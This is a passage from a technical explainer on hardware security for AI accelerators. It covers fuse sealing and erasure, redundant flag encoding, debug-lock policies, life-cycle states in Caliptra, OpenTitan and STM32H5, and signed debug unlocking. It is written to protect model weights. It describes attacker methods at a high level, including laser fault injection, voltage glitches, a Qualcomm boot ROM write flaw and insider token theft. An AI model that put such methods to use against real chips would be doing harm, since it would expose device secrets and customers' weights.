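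Once a partition is complete, the firmware issues a digest command with the partition's address. The controller computes a hash of the contents, called the digest, and burns it beside the data. From then on, it blocks writes to that partition.

When the chip starts, the controller copies the most sensitive partitions into registers, and other circuits use those copies. A disturbance could change a register while the chip is running, so the controller monitors eight check bits for every 64 bits of data. It also recomputes the digest from the registers and compares it with the stored one at semi-random intervals, so an attacker can't easily time a disturbance to fall between two checks. Firmware has to turn on the periodic checks, and CHIPS Alliance recommends locking their settings afterwards.

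According to the hardware specification, these checks don't compare the registers with the fuses themselves. Caliptra's controller derives from OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust that does make that comparison, according to the feature list in Open Se Cura's copy of its code. Caliptra's integration specification also includes a timer for a "consistency check". A chip maker should therefore confirm which comparisons its version makes.

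Some partitions have to stay unsealed. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* gives the life-cycle partition as an example, since a chip's recorded state has to change when the chip comes back for repair. Only the life-cycle controller can access that partition, so firmware can't write to it directly.

Sealing prevents changes, but secrets also need protection from being read. The controller encrypts secret partitions with keys built into the circuit design. Every chip of that design has the same keys, so anyone who extracts them from one chip can use them on the others. The decrypted secrets sit in registers while the chip runs, and a scan chain that included those registers would expose them. CHIPS Alliance tells chip makers to leave those registers off the scan chain, along with the registers that hold the encryption keys and the wires that carry the secrets to other circuits.

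### Erasing a secret from fuses

A discarded chip still contains its unique device secret. Since a burned fuse can't return to 0, the Caliptra controller erases the secret by burning all its remaining 0s to 1s. Every erased chip then holds the same value, so a thief can't learn the original secret by reading it.

The fuse controller erases only partitions that the designer has marked as erasable, and only if someone raises a particular pin before the chip leaves reset. The management processor's start-up code reads the pin and writes a mask of 32 ones to a register. Without that mask, the controller aborts the erasure. A remote attacker therefore can't destroy the identities of a whole fleet through software alone.

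Caliptra's core, the only block that may erase the device secret, then marks the partition as erased, overwrites the data and finally overwrites the digest. It sets the mark first because a power cut partway through would otherwise leave data that fails its integrity checks. The operator lowers the pin, restarts the chip from cold and reads the digest. If the digest doesn't have the expected value, the operator repeats the whole sequence.

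The error-correcting bits stored with the secret need erasing too, because the chip computed them from the secret. There are eight for every 64 bits of data, so those left behind by a 64-byte secret could reveal up to 64 of its 512 bits. A thief still couldn't guess the other 448, but the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware requires erasing the error-correcting bits. Caliptra's own circuits don't erase them, so the chip maker has to add this feature to the fuse memory it buys from a supplier.

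### Storing a flag in several copies

Error correction suits long strings of data, but for a single flag, a designer can store several copies instead. The RP2350, a microcontroller from Raspberry Pi, stores eight copies of each critical flag, including the flag that disables debugging. As Plin (2026) explains in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, the hardware treats a flag as set if at least three copies read as set.

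Suppose that each copy misreads with probability p, independently of the others. A set flag reads as unset only if at most two copies read correctly, so at least six of the eight have to misread. There are 28 ways to choose six copies out of eight, eight ways to choose seven and one way to choose all eight. The chance of losing the flag is therefore

P = 28p^6(1 − p)^2 + 8p^7(1 − p) + p^8.

With p = 0.01, the first term is 2.74 × 10^−11 and the others add less than one per cent to it. The total is about 2.75 × 10^−11, or 3 in 100 billion.

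An unset flag reads as set if three or more copies misread, which is far more likely. The same chip stores the access locks on its fuse memory in three copies and takes a majority vote. Assuming again that p = 0.01, the encodings compare as follows:

| Encoding | Set flag reads as unset | Unset flag reads as set |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Three copies, majority | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
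| Eight copies, three needed | 3 in 100 billion | 1 in 18,500 |

The low threshold makes errors fall mostly on the side of closed debugging, which inconveniences an engineer but exposes nothing.

The formula holds only if errors are independent, and many are not. A dip in the supply voltage while the chip reads its fuses can affect all eight copies at once. If one startup in a million had a dip that made every copy read as 0, the flag would fail about 36,000 times as often as the formula predicts. An attacker can also cause such a dip.

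The formula also leaves out the circuit that acts on the flag. On the RP2350, trusted software can override the flag through an ordinary register. Plin used a laser to change that register, which re-enabled debugging without altering the stored flag.

### Permanent and reversible debug locks

Before a chip ships, its maker has to decide whether anyone will be able to open the debug port again. Silicon Labs, which makes microcontrollers for connected devices, leaves the choice to its customers. Silicon Labs' *Introduction to Secure Debug* describes three locks and two ways of unlocking for its Series 2 chips:

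| Policy | Silicon Labs lock | What reopens the port | What the maker can learn from a failed chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed for good | Permanent | Nothing | Only what tests without the port reveal |
| Reopenable by signature | Secure | A signed authorisation | The state of the chip with its contents in place |
| Reopenable after erasure | Standard | Erasing the chip | Whether the hardware works, but not what it held |

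A permanent lock leaves no signing key to steal and no unlocking procedure to attack. However, Silicon Labs lists diagnosing field failures and servicing products among the reasons for unlocking a part, and a permanent lock rules out both. It also prevents customers from reprogramming stock they have already locked.

Signed unlocking preserves the evidence, but its security depends on the private key. An attacker who steals the key, or persuades its holder to sign, can read whatever the chip holds at the time.

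Erasure requires no trusted key holder. An accelerator's operator loses little, because they can reload the weights from the encrypted file. But erasure also removes the registers and memory contents that an engineer most wants to see after a crash. It protects the weights only if it removes every copy, including those in on-chip SRAM.

Caliptra combines a signature with partial erasure. When someone requests debugging on a production chip, the hardware clears the device secret from its registers before opening any port. The secret stays in the fuses, so the chip can use it again after a normal restart. CHIPS Alliance also requires Caliptra to alert the rest of the chip so other circuits can clear their own secrets. Model weights are among those secrets only if the accelerator's designer includes them.

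A maker can also put a Caliptra chip into a state called PROD_END, which permanently prevents it from entering the stage that allows full testing of returned parts. But signed debugging remains possible.

On Jetson modules, disabling the debug port and locking the fuses are separate decisions. A user's fuse readout in the forum thread *Fuse Burning Failure on Jetson Orin Nano JP6.2.2 (r36.5)* shows ArmJtagDisable at 1 and SecurityMode at 0. Burning SecurityMode blocks most further fuse burning. It had not been burned on this module, so the other fuses could still be changed even though the JTAG port was disabled.

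The best policy depends on what a failed part is worth. A permanent lock makes sense for a cheap sensor, since the maker can replace a broken one and may never want to examine it. A data-centre accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, and an undiagnosed fault may recur in thousands of others. Signed unlocking that first clears the weights suits an accelerator better, even though engineers lose some of the evidence.

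### Fuses burned by mistake

Mistakes in burning fuses are also permanent. Nvidia's *Fuse Operations* urges Jetson Orin users to run the burning command first in a test mode that does everything except burn the fuses. It also recommends burning all the fuses in a single operation, because a partly fused module may have problems that Nvidia hasn't documented.

The Orin Nano readout above shows a conflict that retrying could not fix. The user had requested the value 0x20b (binary 1000001011) for a field called BootSecurityInfo, but the field held 0x1e0 (binary 0111100000), a value that Nvidia's factory burns into Orin modules. Reaching the requested value would have meant returning four burned bits to 0. The tool burned neither that field nor SecurityMode, so the user could still try other settings.

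Other users lost their modules. In *Jetson Orin Nano 8GB no output after burning SecurityMode fuse*, a developer preparing a board for production read the fuses and found that the key hash was all zeros. The developer burned SecurityMode anyway, and the board stopped responding on every interface. The module probably began to require signed software but had no valid key hash to check it against.

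In *Orin NX 16G bricked after fused, no recovery usb available*, Hnil.DN reported a module that no longer entered its USB recovery mode. A reply pointed out that two bits in one of the reserved fuse fields disable that mode, and advised leaving one bit of BootSecurityInfo at 0. Hnil.DN objected that Nvidia's fuse specification described that bit only as reserved. These individual reports don't indicate how often such mistakes happen, but they do suggest trying a fuse configuration on one expendable module before burning a whole batch.

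### Flaws in permanent boot code

The fuses hold the hash of the firmware key, but code has to check a key against it. The first code to run comes from the boot ROM, a memory whose contents the maker sets during manufacturing. Nobody can change that code afterward, so attackers cannot replace it, but the maker cannot correct it either.

In April 2026, the security company Kaspersky disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of several Qualcomm chips. Its industrial-security team announced that Alexander Kozlov and Sergey Anufrienko would present the work at Black Hat Asia in Singapore (Kaspersky ICS CERT, 2026). According to Daily Guardian's *Kaspersky flags Qualcomm chip vulnerability risk*, the flaw affects seven series of chips for phones, cars and connected devices, and may affect other chips. Kaspersky had reported it to Qualcomm in March 2025.

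When the software on a phone with a Qualcomm chip no longer starts, a technician can put the chip into Emergency Download Mode and load new software over a protocol called Sahara. This happens before the operating system and its protections are running. OffSeq's *Breaking down the new Qualcomm chip vulnerability*, a summary of Kaspersky's blog post, describes a flaw in this repair feature that lets an attacker write any value to any memory address at that stage. The attacker can then interfere with the code and data that the signature check relies on, even though the fused key hash is still correct.

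The attacker needs physical access for only a few minutes. www1.ru's *Snapdragon smartphones are vulnerable* (2026) therefore warns that someone could infect a device during repair or delivery. Kaspersky (2026) says an attacker could access any data stored on the device, as well as its camera and microphone, and in some circumstances take full control. That data would include any model stored on the phone, although Kaspersky's research was not about stealing models.

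Accounts differ on how long an infection lasts. According to www1.ru, Anufrienko said that attackers use vulnerabilities of this kind to install malware that nobody can remove. According to OffSeq's summary of this particular flaw, the malicious code doesn't appear to survive a full power cycle. The summary also reports no known attacks.

Qualcomm plans to correct the flaw in future designs, but it can't patch the chips it has already sold. Owners of affected devices can only limit who handles them and use authorised repair shops. Some other chipmakers reserve a few fuses for small corrections to the boot code, which lets them repair chips still in the factory.

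## Life-cycle states: opening and closing access by stage

Life-cycle states let a chip's maker test the chip first, then close its test ports before writing any secrets. The chip can only move forward through these states. The maker needs every port open to test a blank chip, which holds nothing worth stealing. Once the chip is running in a server, it holds a device secret and a customer's weights, and hardly anyone needs those ports.

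Caliptra's documentation describes such a scheme in detail. Version 2.1 of the Caliptra subsystem takes its life-cycle controller from OpenTitan. This circuit tracks the life-cycle state and approves changes to it.

### The states and the access each one gives

A chip built around Caliptra has up to four debug ports. Three lead to the life-cycle controller, Caliptra's core and its management processor. The fourth is a chip-level port, which the designer can use for the rest of the accelerator. The access table in CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide covers every state except Invalid, which comes from the CHIPS Alliance hardware specification:

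| State | Purpose | Open debug ports | Open scan chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Blank chip from the foundry | Controller | None |
| TestUnlocked 0–7 | Factory tests | All | Whole chip |
| TestLocked 0–7 | Transport between sites | Controller | None |
| Manuf | Writing keys and identity | Controller, chip-level | None |
| Manuf, debug unlocked | Finding faults in the factory | All | Outside Caliptra, if the designer allows |
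| Prod | Normal use | Controller | None |
| Prod, debug unlocked | Finding faults in the field | All | Outside Caliptra, if the designer allows |
| ProdEnd | Normal use, with no return to the maker | Controller | None |
| RMA | Examining a returned chip | All | Whole chip |
| Scrap | Disposal | Controller | None |
| Invalid | Corrupted or tampered state | Controller | None |

RMA stands for "return material authorisation". The controller's port stays open in every state because engineers use it to read the state and request a change. The two "debug unlocked" rows describe temporary modes, and entering one doesn't change the state in the fuses.

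### Why a chip can't go back

OpenTitan stores the state in 20 words of fuse memory. After the chip leaves Raw, each word holds one of two random patterns, A or B, which the maker chooses before manufacture. B has a 1 wherever A has one, plus some others, so the controller can burn B over A but nobody can turn B back into A. The later states differ only in the last five words:

| OpenTitan state | Word 15 | Word 16 | Word 17 | Word 18 | Word 19 |
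|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TestUnlocked7 | A | A | A | A | A |
| Dev | B | A | A | A | A |
| Prod | A | B | A | A | A |
| ProdEnd | A | A | B | A | A |
| RMA | B | B | A | B | B |
| Scrap | B | B | B | B | B |

An attacker would have to change word 16 from B to A to take a Prod chip back to testing. A Prod chip can still enter RMA, which needs only three changes from A to B. A ProdEnd chip can't, because its word 17 is B and RMA needs an A there. Caliptra must use somewhat different combinations, since its chips pass through Manuf, the counterpart of Dev, before Prod. In OpenTitan's encoding, going from Dev to Prod would require changing word 15 from B back to A.

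An attacker might instead try to make the chip misread its fuses. OpenTitan's fuse controller therefore reads the state once, then checks it twice, first in ascending and then in descending address order. If every fuse reads as 0, the state is Raw, which opens nothing useful. A pattern that matches no state counts as Invalid, and the chip stays inert. The signals that open the ports have four bits each, and only one of the 16 possible values means "open".

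Most forward transitions also require a token, which is a 128-bit password. The fuses hold only a hash of each token, so reading them doesn't reveal the token itself. OpenTitan allows 24 transition attempts over the chip's life, whether or not they succeed. The controller counts each attempt before checking the token, so cutting the power after a wrong guess doesn't restore the attempt. Even if an attacker could spend all 24 attempts on guesses, the chance of success would be 24/2^128, or about 7 × 10^−38.

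CHIPS Alliance refers chip makers to OpenTitan for this limit. A Caliptra chip that went through all eight unlocked test states, production, return and disposal would use 19 transitions, leaving five for mistakes. A vandal who can reach the controller's port could presumably use up the remaining attempts with wrong tokens, and the maker could then no longer move the chip into RMA.

### Leaving Raw and testing the wafer

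A Caliptra chip leaves the foundry in the Raw state, with all its fuses at 0. The tester connects to the controller's port and supplies the Raw unlock token, which moves the chip to TestUnlocked0. All chips of a design share this token. A blank chip has no stored data to check the token against, so the designer builds the token's hash into the circuit.

Anyone who learns the token can open every blank chip of that design. The foundry may not need the full token. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) points out that a foundry can reconstruct a circuit from the layout it manufactures, and this circuit contains the token's hash. Caliptra has an optional temporary unlock for early fuse tests, which requires only the hash and lasts until the next reset. A dishonest foundry could use this unlock to test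 surplus chips before selling them illegally. It would not obtain any customer's secrets, because blank chips don't contain them.

In TestUnlocked0, the tester can use every port and scan chain to look for defects. It also burns the tokens for later transitions and the hash of a password for factory debugging, then runs more tests. According to CHIPS Alliance's integration specification, all the transition tokens share one partition, which the maker can seal only once. If the tester hasn't burned the RMA token by then, the token's field stays at 0, and the maker can never put that chip into the return state.

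A dishonest tester could copy the tokens at this stage. The RMA token is the most valuable because it can reopen the chip years later. Since the fuses need only hashes, the maker could withhold the RMA token and give the test site just its hash. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* also requires a different RMA token for each chip, so that a leaked token can't open other chips.

The tester could also interfere with secrets written later. OpenTitan's hardware prevents software from writing the root secrets during the test states, but according to its documentation, a malicious tester could get around this through the scan chains. The tester might then plant a secret it already knew.

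Chips often travel to another site for packaging and further tests. Before they leave, the tester can move them to a TestLocked state, which closes the same ports as Raw. The next site needs another token to reopen the ports, and the maker can give each chip its own. Anyone who steals a shipment therefore gets inert chips, even if they have the shared Raw token.

### Writing the keys and certifying the chip

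After testing, the tester supplies a token to enter the Manuf state, which closes the scan chains before the device secret goes in. The provisioning guide's table shows that only the chip-level debug port reopens in Manuf, although its text describes debug access as open again. The ports into the core and the management processor stay closed.

The tester then burns the hashes of the firmware and debug keys. It also has Caliptra's core write the seed of the unique device secret, because the fuse controller accepts that seed only from the core. The maker must write all the debug-key hashes in this state and seal their partition.

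An engineer who finds a fault at this stage can still open the remaining ports. The engineer raises a pin before the chip starts, and the core clears the device secret from its registers. The engineer then sends the factory password, which the core hashes and compares with the value stored in the fuses. CHIPS Alliance chose a password over a signature to keep this step simple, reasoning that it takes place in an authorised facility.

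That trust also covers the key hashes. A dishonest employee could burn the hash of a private debug key into one of the eight slots, and the chip would accept that person's signatures for the rest of its life. The hashes aren't secret, so the maker can look for such additions by reading them back before sealing the partition.

Next, the chip needs a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a genuine chip. The core generates a certificate request and adds an authentication code that depends on a secret key. The tester passes both to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that holds the maker's signing key. The module checks the code before signing. Without that check, the tester could submit its own public key and get a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist. A key broker might later send real weights to an impostor using that certificate.

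Caliptra uses two certificates, one with a conventional 96-byte signature and one with a quantum-resistant 4,627-byte signature. By default, the maker stores them outside the fuses, in ordinary non-volatile memory or on a service the chip can reach.

Who signs the certificate depends on how the chip is sold. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, distinguishes three cases. A company that designs chips for its own use writes the secret and signs the certificate itself. A maker that builds for one customer writes the secret, collects the certificate request and sends it securely to the customer, who signs it when the chip arrives. A maker that sells on the open market does all of these steps itself, so buyers have to trust its factory and its signing key.

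### Entering production

Finally, the tester supplies the token that moves the chip to Prod, which closes every port except the controller's. A chip left in Manuf can also run normal software, but its chip-level port stays open. A factory could ship such a chip by mistake or on purpose, so the operator can check the chip's state through the controller's port when it arrives.

Once the chip is in production, the owner can have the core add up to four random eight-byte values, known as field entropy. These help protect against a factory that secretly kept a copy of the device secret. The factory would not know the added values, so it could not compute any key that depended on them.

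An attacker at the operator's site can still read the chip's state and request transitions. Opening the other ports requires either the RMA token or a valid signature for production debugging.

### The limits of ProdEnd

A chip in Prod can later move to ProdEnd, which rules out RMA but still allows signed debugging. The provisioning guide is unclear about the debugging. Its access table lists only the controller's port for ProdEnd, with no "debug unlocked" row, but its text counts both Prod and ProdEnd as production states and says that production debugging uses signatures. The hardware specification is explicit, with a second ProdEnd row in its table showing that a signed unlock can open the chip-level port and the scan chains outside Caliptra.

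ProdEnd therefore permanently closes the scan chains inside the root of trust, which only RMA would have reopened. It protects model weights much less, because the accelerator's memories and multipliers are outside the root of trust, and someone with a valid debug signature may still be able to reach them.

The chip maker can restrict this access further. Caliptra's core grants a debug level, but it takes effect only if mask registers on the chip also allow it. One passage in the hardware specification applies these masks only in Prod, but its tables also apply them in ProdEnd, so a maker should test what its own chip does. To close access completely, the maker could seal the debug-key partition with every slot empty. An attacker would then need a pair of public keys whose combined hash was all zeros, and nobody has a practical way to find one. The maker would also permanently lose signed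 debugging on that chip.

### Returning a chip to its maker

If the maker can't diagnose a chip's failure through signed debugging, it can move the chip from Prod to RMA, which reopens every debug port and scan chain, including those inside Caliptra. The maker needs the RMA token and must hold a particular pin high until the transition finishes. If the pin isn't held high, the controller discards the request, so an attacker can't use a stolen token through software alone.

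As the chip enters RMA, Caliptra's core clears the device secret and field entropy from its registers, as it does for signed debugging. From RMA, the chip can move only to Scrap, so the operator has to replace it even if the maker finds nothing wrong.

OpenTitan clears more. Before it allows RMA, its hardware erases the owner's code and data from flash memory and verifies the erasure. It also includes the life-cycle state in the calculation of keys. In simplified form,

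key = KDF(root secret, life-cycle state),

where KDF is a function that derives keys from a secret. The same chip produces one key in Prod and an unrelated key in RMA. Engineers examining it can't decrypt anything that the owner encrypted in Prod, and the maker can't use RMA to impersonate the owner's chip.

Neither scheme clears the accelerator's weights unless its designer builds that in. Weights in HBM will usually have faded by the time a chip reaches the maker's laboratory, but they are more exposed if a technician opens the chip on site soon after it has been running. Flash memory on the board keeps its contents in both cases.

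The maker must also store the RMA tokens for years. At 16 bytes each, a million tokens take up only 16 megabytes, so the list is easy to store and easy to steal, though a thief would still need physical access to each chip. If the maker loses the list, nobody can unlock the returned chips.

### Disposing of a chip

A chip can enter Scrap, which disables everything but the controller's port, from any state except Invalid. The transition requires holding the physical pin high but doesn't require a token. CHIPS Alliance's main specification aims to let the platform's owner authorise life-cycle changes, but Scrap doesn't require the owner's consent. This adds little risk, since someone who can hold the pin high could also break the chip.

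CHIPS Alliance's documents differ on whether a chip erases its secrets in the Scrap state. According to the provisioning guide, it does. But according to the hardware specification, Caliptra's core stays in reset in Scrap, so it can't erase the device secret, and no other block may do so. An operator should therefore run the separate erasure procedure and check that it worked before moving the chip to Scrap.

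The scrap state also makes a chip harder to resell. Raj and colleagues describe testing and recycling facilities that sell used chips as new. A buyer would quickly notice that a chip in the scrap state can't run any code.

The controller responds to an attack by entering a temporary state that works like Scrap but ends at the next power cycle. If it entered Scrap itself, a false alarm would destroy the chip. CHIPS Alliance recommends letting any voltage and clock monitors trigger the temporary state, so that a suspicious disturbance shuts the chip down until someone restarts it. A reset that interrupts a transition while the controller is burning fuses can still permanently corrupt the recorded state.

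### Other ways to divide the stages

OpenTitan separates a chip's manufacturing state from its ownership. Fuses record the manufacturing state, and the chip can't return to an earlier one. Flash memory, which software can change, records whether the chip currently has an owner, so the chip can pass to a new owner without reopening any debug port. The two records are connected in one way, which is that a chip in the Raw or TestUnlocked state must have no identity.

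OpenTitan also rules out debugging in production, except by moving a chip permanently to RMA. Its designers considered a temporary unlock, which would have to expire after a set time and number of restarts and use a fresh challenge for each request. They rejected it because an outsider could take control of the processor without the processor detecting it. Caliptra allows signed debugging, but clears its own secrets first. The designs probably differ because OpenTitan is itself the security chip, whereas Caliptra is a small part of a much larger chip, and most faults will be elsewhere on that chip.

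STMicroelectronics' STM32H5 microcontrollers can return to an earlier life-cycle state. *Product state* describes six states: Open, Provisioning, iROT-Provisioned, TZ-Closed, Closed and Locked. The middle states let up to three companies load their software in turn. The first installs the root of trust and moves the chip to iROT-Provisioned. The second adds the other secure software and moves the chip to TZ-Closed, and the third adds the ordinary application. Each company can protect its work before passing the chip on.

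When a chip is in the Closed state, an authorised engineer can reopen debugging or return the chip to an earlier state, which STMicroelectronics calls regression. This is safe only if the chip first erases what the companies loaded or makes it unreadable. The hardware encryption key helps because it is unique to each chip in every state except Open. When a chip is in the Locked state, nobody can reopen debugging or return it to an earlier state.

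| | Caliptra | OpenTitan | STM32H5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the chip return to an earlier state? | No | No, but ownership can change | Yes, from Closed |
| Debugging while in service | With a signature | Not available | With authentication, in Closed |
| Most restrictive working state | ProdEnd, which still allows signed debugging | ProdEnd, with no debugging or return | Locked, with no debugging or regression |

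STMicroelectronics' Locked state and OpenTitan's ProdEnd are thus final in a way that Caliptra's ProdEnd is not, a difference that is easy to miss when comparing chips by state name.

### Use in AI chips

Trippel and colleagues work at Google and Microsoft, which both design AI accelerators. Their involvement shows that companies that could use Caliptra are interested in it, but neither their slides nor the provisioning guide names a product that contains it, such as a particular TPU or Microsoft accelerator.

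The public record is clearer for smaller devices. Google's Open Se Cura, an open research platform for low-power machine learning, includes OpenTitan's code. Nvidia's Jetson modules use individual fuse settings, a simpler scheme than Caliptra's sequence of states.

If a maker announced that its accelerator used Caliptra, buyers would still not know how well the factory had closed off access to it. CHIPS Alliance intends makers to adopt the reference code unchanged, but leaves physical integration to them. CHIPS Alliance (2025) plans to support a Caliptra trademark, an independent security review and the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. However, the provisioning guide is only advice, and a maker can use the trademark without following it.

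A buyer would therefore have to ask the maker for the details that affect the weights: which state the chips ship in, whose debug keys are in the fuses, which debug levels the masks allow, and who holds the RMA tokens. The buyer can check the chips' state through the controller's port, but has to rely on the maker's word or an outside audit to know who holds the tokens.

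## Signed debug unlocking, step by step

An engineer who wants to debug a chip in production has to prove that the chip's maker allows it. The simplest proof is a password, which could be the same for every chip, with only its hash stored in the fuses. But every repair centre would need the password, and JTAG carries it unencrypted over a wire that a thief can tap. One leak would unlock debugging on every chip of that design, and the maker couldn't change a hash it had already burned into the fuses.

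If each chip has its own random token, a leaked token exposes only that chip. But the token never changes, so a technician who unlocks an accelerator for a legitimate repair can keep a copy and use it a year later, when the accelerator holds another customer's weights. As with RMA tokens, the maker also has to store a token for every chip and send the right one to each repair centre.

Caliptra nevertheless relies on a hashed 256-bit token for debugging in the factory. Comparing the hashes takes the same time whichever byte differs, so an attacker learns nothing by timing it. The chip holds no weights at this stage, and the token stops working once the chip enters production, so a copy kept by a dishonest tester would then be useless.

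A password can also be adequate when unlocking leaves nothing to steal. STMicroelectronics' *Debug Authentication STM32H7RS How to Introduction* describes a microcontroller that a password can only return to its open state. This is safe if the chip erases its contents in the process. An engineer needs certificates to debug the chip without that reset.

### Caliptra's production unlock

In production, Caliptra requires a signature over a nonce that the chip has just generated. The private key stays with the signer, and a technician who keeps a copy of the signed reply can't use it again.

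The engineer raises the debug pin before the Caliptra subsystem leaves reset, then sets a request bit. The engineer can also pause the start-up sequence, because the boot ROM might otherwise check for that bit before it is set. When the chip detects the request, the hardware clears the device secret and field entropy from its registers. The boot ROM then opens a mailbox, a shared memory through which the engineer and Caliptra's core exchange messages.

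CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification sets out three messages. The engineer sends an eight-byte request for a debug level from 1 to 8. The core answers with an 84-byte challenge, which contains a four-byte length, the chip's 32-byte identifier and a 48-byte nonce. The engineer passes the challenge to whoever holds the signing keys and sends back the signed reply:

| Field of the reply | Bytes | Purpose |
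|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 | Detecting a message of the wrong size |
| Device identifier | 32 | Preventing use on another chip |
| Debug level | 1 | Preventing a change of level |
| Reserved | 3 | Space for later use |
| Nonce | 48 | Preventing replay |
| ECC P-384 public key | 96 | Checking the conventional signature |
| ML-DSA-87 public key | 2,592 | Checking the quantum-resistant signature |
| ECC P-384 signature | 96 | Proving approval |
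| ML-DSA-87 signature | 4,628 | Proving approval |
| Total | 7,500 | |

The length field must contain 0x753, or 1,875, because it gives the length in four-byte units. The ML-DSA-87 signature takes up 62 per cent of the reply, and the signature and its public key together take up 96 per cent. Without them, the reply would be 280 bytes. The extra size adds little time, since JTAG at 20 megahertz can carry the whole reply in three milliseconds before overhead.

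The chip requires both signatures because someone might break either algorithm. A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate an ECC private key from the public key, which every reply contains. Nobody knows an efficient way for a quantum computer to calculate an ML-DSA private key from its public key, but cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses in ML-DSA. The maker can't wait to see which algorithm stays secure, because it seals the key hashes in the factory and the chip may stay in service for many years.

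### How the chip checks the reply

The boot ROM first compares the length field with the size of the message. It rejects a level of zero or one higher than the number of debug keys in use. It then looks up the key hash for the requested level. Each hash is 48 bytes long, so the hash for level L is at

address = start + 48(L − 1).

The ROM hashes the two public keys together and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who stole only the ECC private key couldn't pair it with a new ML-DSA key, because the joint hash wouldn't match. If the hashes match, the ROM verifies both signatures, which cover the nonce, the device identifier, the level and the reserved bytes.

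The nonce prevents replay, but an attacker who could predict the next nonce could get a reply signed in advance. The ROM therefore runs health tests on its random number source. By default, one of them fails if the source produces the same bit 41 times in a row.

The device identifier prevents someone from using a reply for a broken chip on a working one. The signer can also use it to see which chip the engineer wants to open. An engineer with approval for level 2 can't get level 5 by changing the level byte in the reply, because the signatures would no longer match and the ROM would compare the public keys with the hash for level 5.

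These protections work only if the ROM confirms that the returned identifier and nonce match the ones it sent. CHIPS Alliance describes both fields as copies of the challenge but doesn't list this comparison among its checks, so an auditor should look for it in the code. According to the CHIPS Alliance hardware specification, the management processor copies the stored hashes from the fuses into registers before the unlock begins. Software that could change those registers could substitute the hash of an attacker's keys.

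The exchange can also take place after start-up, with Caliptra's updatable firmware making the checks. The debug pin must still have been high before the chip left reset, so software on the chip can't start an unlock by itself. But if the board maker connects the pin to the BMC, the small computer that manages the server, anyone who controls the BMC can raise the pin remotely and restart the chip.

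### Clearing secrets before opening the port

Caliptra clears its secrets before it checks any signature, so an attacker who raises the pin and then sends a bad reply learns nothing. However, the chip can't use its normal identity until it restarts with the pin low. Even an attacker with stolen signing keys couldn't read the device secret from the registers, because it is cleared before the ports open.

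Without that secret, the chip can't derive its usual keys. Caliptra also makes some of its long-lived keys depend on the life-cycle state and on whether debugging is locked. Data encrypted with those keys in normal use therefore stays unreadable during debugging. NCC Group (2023) audited Caliptra against a related requirement, that certificates made during debugging must not lead back to the maker's signature on the chip's identity. This is meant to prevent a chip being debugged from passing itself off to a remote party as one in normal use.

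None of these measures erases model weights, which the accelerator's own circuits have to clear. The July 2025 version of CHIPS Alliance's main Caliptra specification makes each asset's owner responsible for removing, disabling or protecting the asset before the chip enters an insecure mode. It also acknowledges that debugging can expose any tenant's raw, unencrypted registers.

The accelerator also has to clear its memory just before the ports open, even if it already did so when it first detected the pin. Suppose an engineer looking for an intermittent fault raises the pin, restarts the accelerator and lets it load a model. When the fault appears hours later, the engineer requests a debug level from the running firmware. The first clearing erased an empty memory, so without a second one the weights would be exposed.

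Caliptra's design allows this step because the core passes the approved level to the rest of the chip, which has final control over access. A designer can keep the ports closed until a separate circuit has overwritten HBM, the weight buffers and any registers that hold intermediate results. That circuit can leave error codes and program counters intact, so the engineer has some evidence of the fault.

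Overwriting may fail if the fault has disabled the memory controller. In that case the ports should stay closed, and the engineer can cut the power and wait for the memory's contents to fade. Before selling the chip, the maker can test the arrangement by filling every memory with a known pattern, unlocking each level in turn and searching the output for the pattern.

### Debug levels and mask registers

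When a reply passes every check, Caliptra records the approved level as a single bit in an eight-bit register. Level L sets the register to 2^(L−1), so level 3 gives 00000100. Each level has its own key hash, so the maker can give different teams different keys. A higher number doesn't mean wider access, and the key for level 5 doesn't open level 2 unless the designer used the same keys for both.

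Level 1 opens the debug ports of Caliptra's core and its management processor. The hardware specification also calls this level 0, after the position of its bit. The chip's designer decides what the other levels open. An accelerator might use the first four like this, with the last three rows as illustrations:

| Level | Access | Clear the weights first? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caliptra's core and management processor | Yes |
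| 2 | Error codes and temperatures | No |
| 3 | Processors that schedule the accelerator's work | Yes |
| 4 | Scan chains outside Caliptra | Yes |

Level 1 covers only the root of trust and its helper, but the management processor controls the rest of the chip over the internal bus. An engineer who can halt that processor and issue commands through it may be able to read the accelerator's memory.

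Mask registers let the designer extend a debug level to the chip-level port and to scan chains outside Caliptra. Their output joins the ordinary debug signals at an OR gate. In simplified form,

port open = S OR (G AND M),

where S means that the life-cycle state already opens the port, G that Caliptra has granted the level, and M that the mask connects this level to the port. In production S is 0, so the port opens only if G and M are both 1. Where S is already 1, as it is during factory tests, the mask can't close the port.

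The designer can fix the masks when integrating Caliptra into the chip or have the management processor's boot code set them. CHIPS Alliance expects the management processor to lock the configuration registers once it has finished. If a mask remained writable, an engineer with approval to read temperatures might be able to connect the same level to the scan chains. Caliptra also has a wiring option for debugging that allows every sender on the internal bus to configure these registers. A maker should check that no production chip uses this option.

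### Arm's Authenticated Debug Access Control

Caliptra's protocol works only on chips that contain Caliptra. The processor designer Arm thought secure debugging had spread slowly partly because there was no common standard, and it worked with other companies on a protocol for many kinds of chip. Arm's *Authenticated Debug Access Control* (2022), or ADAC, covers devices from small sensors to servers.

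The engineer's software requests a challenge, and the chip sends a random 32-byte value. The software answers with a chain of certificates and a signed token. The root certificate normally contains a public key that the chip already trusts through its fuses. The matching private key signs the next certificate, and so on down the chain. The private key for the last certificate signs the token together with the challenge. The software sends each piece separately, so a small chip needs little memory and can stop at the first invalid piece.

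The token can request up to 128 permissions, with one bit for each. Every certificate contains a mask of the permissions it allows, and the chip has a fixed mask of its own. If R is the request, C the permissions that all the certificates allow, M the chip's mask and V its fixed settings, the engineer receives

P = (R AND C AND M) OR (V AND NOT M).

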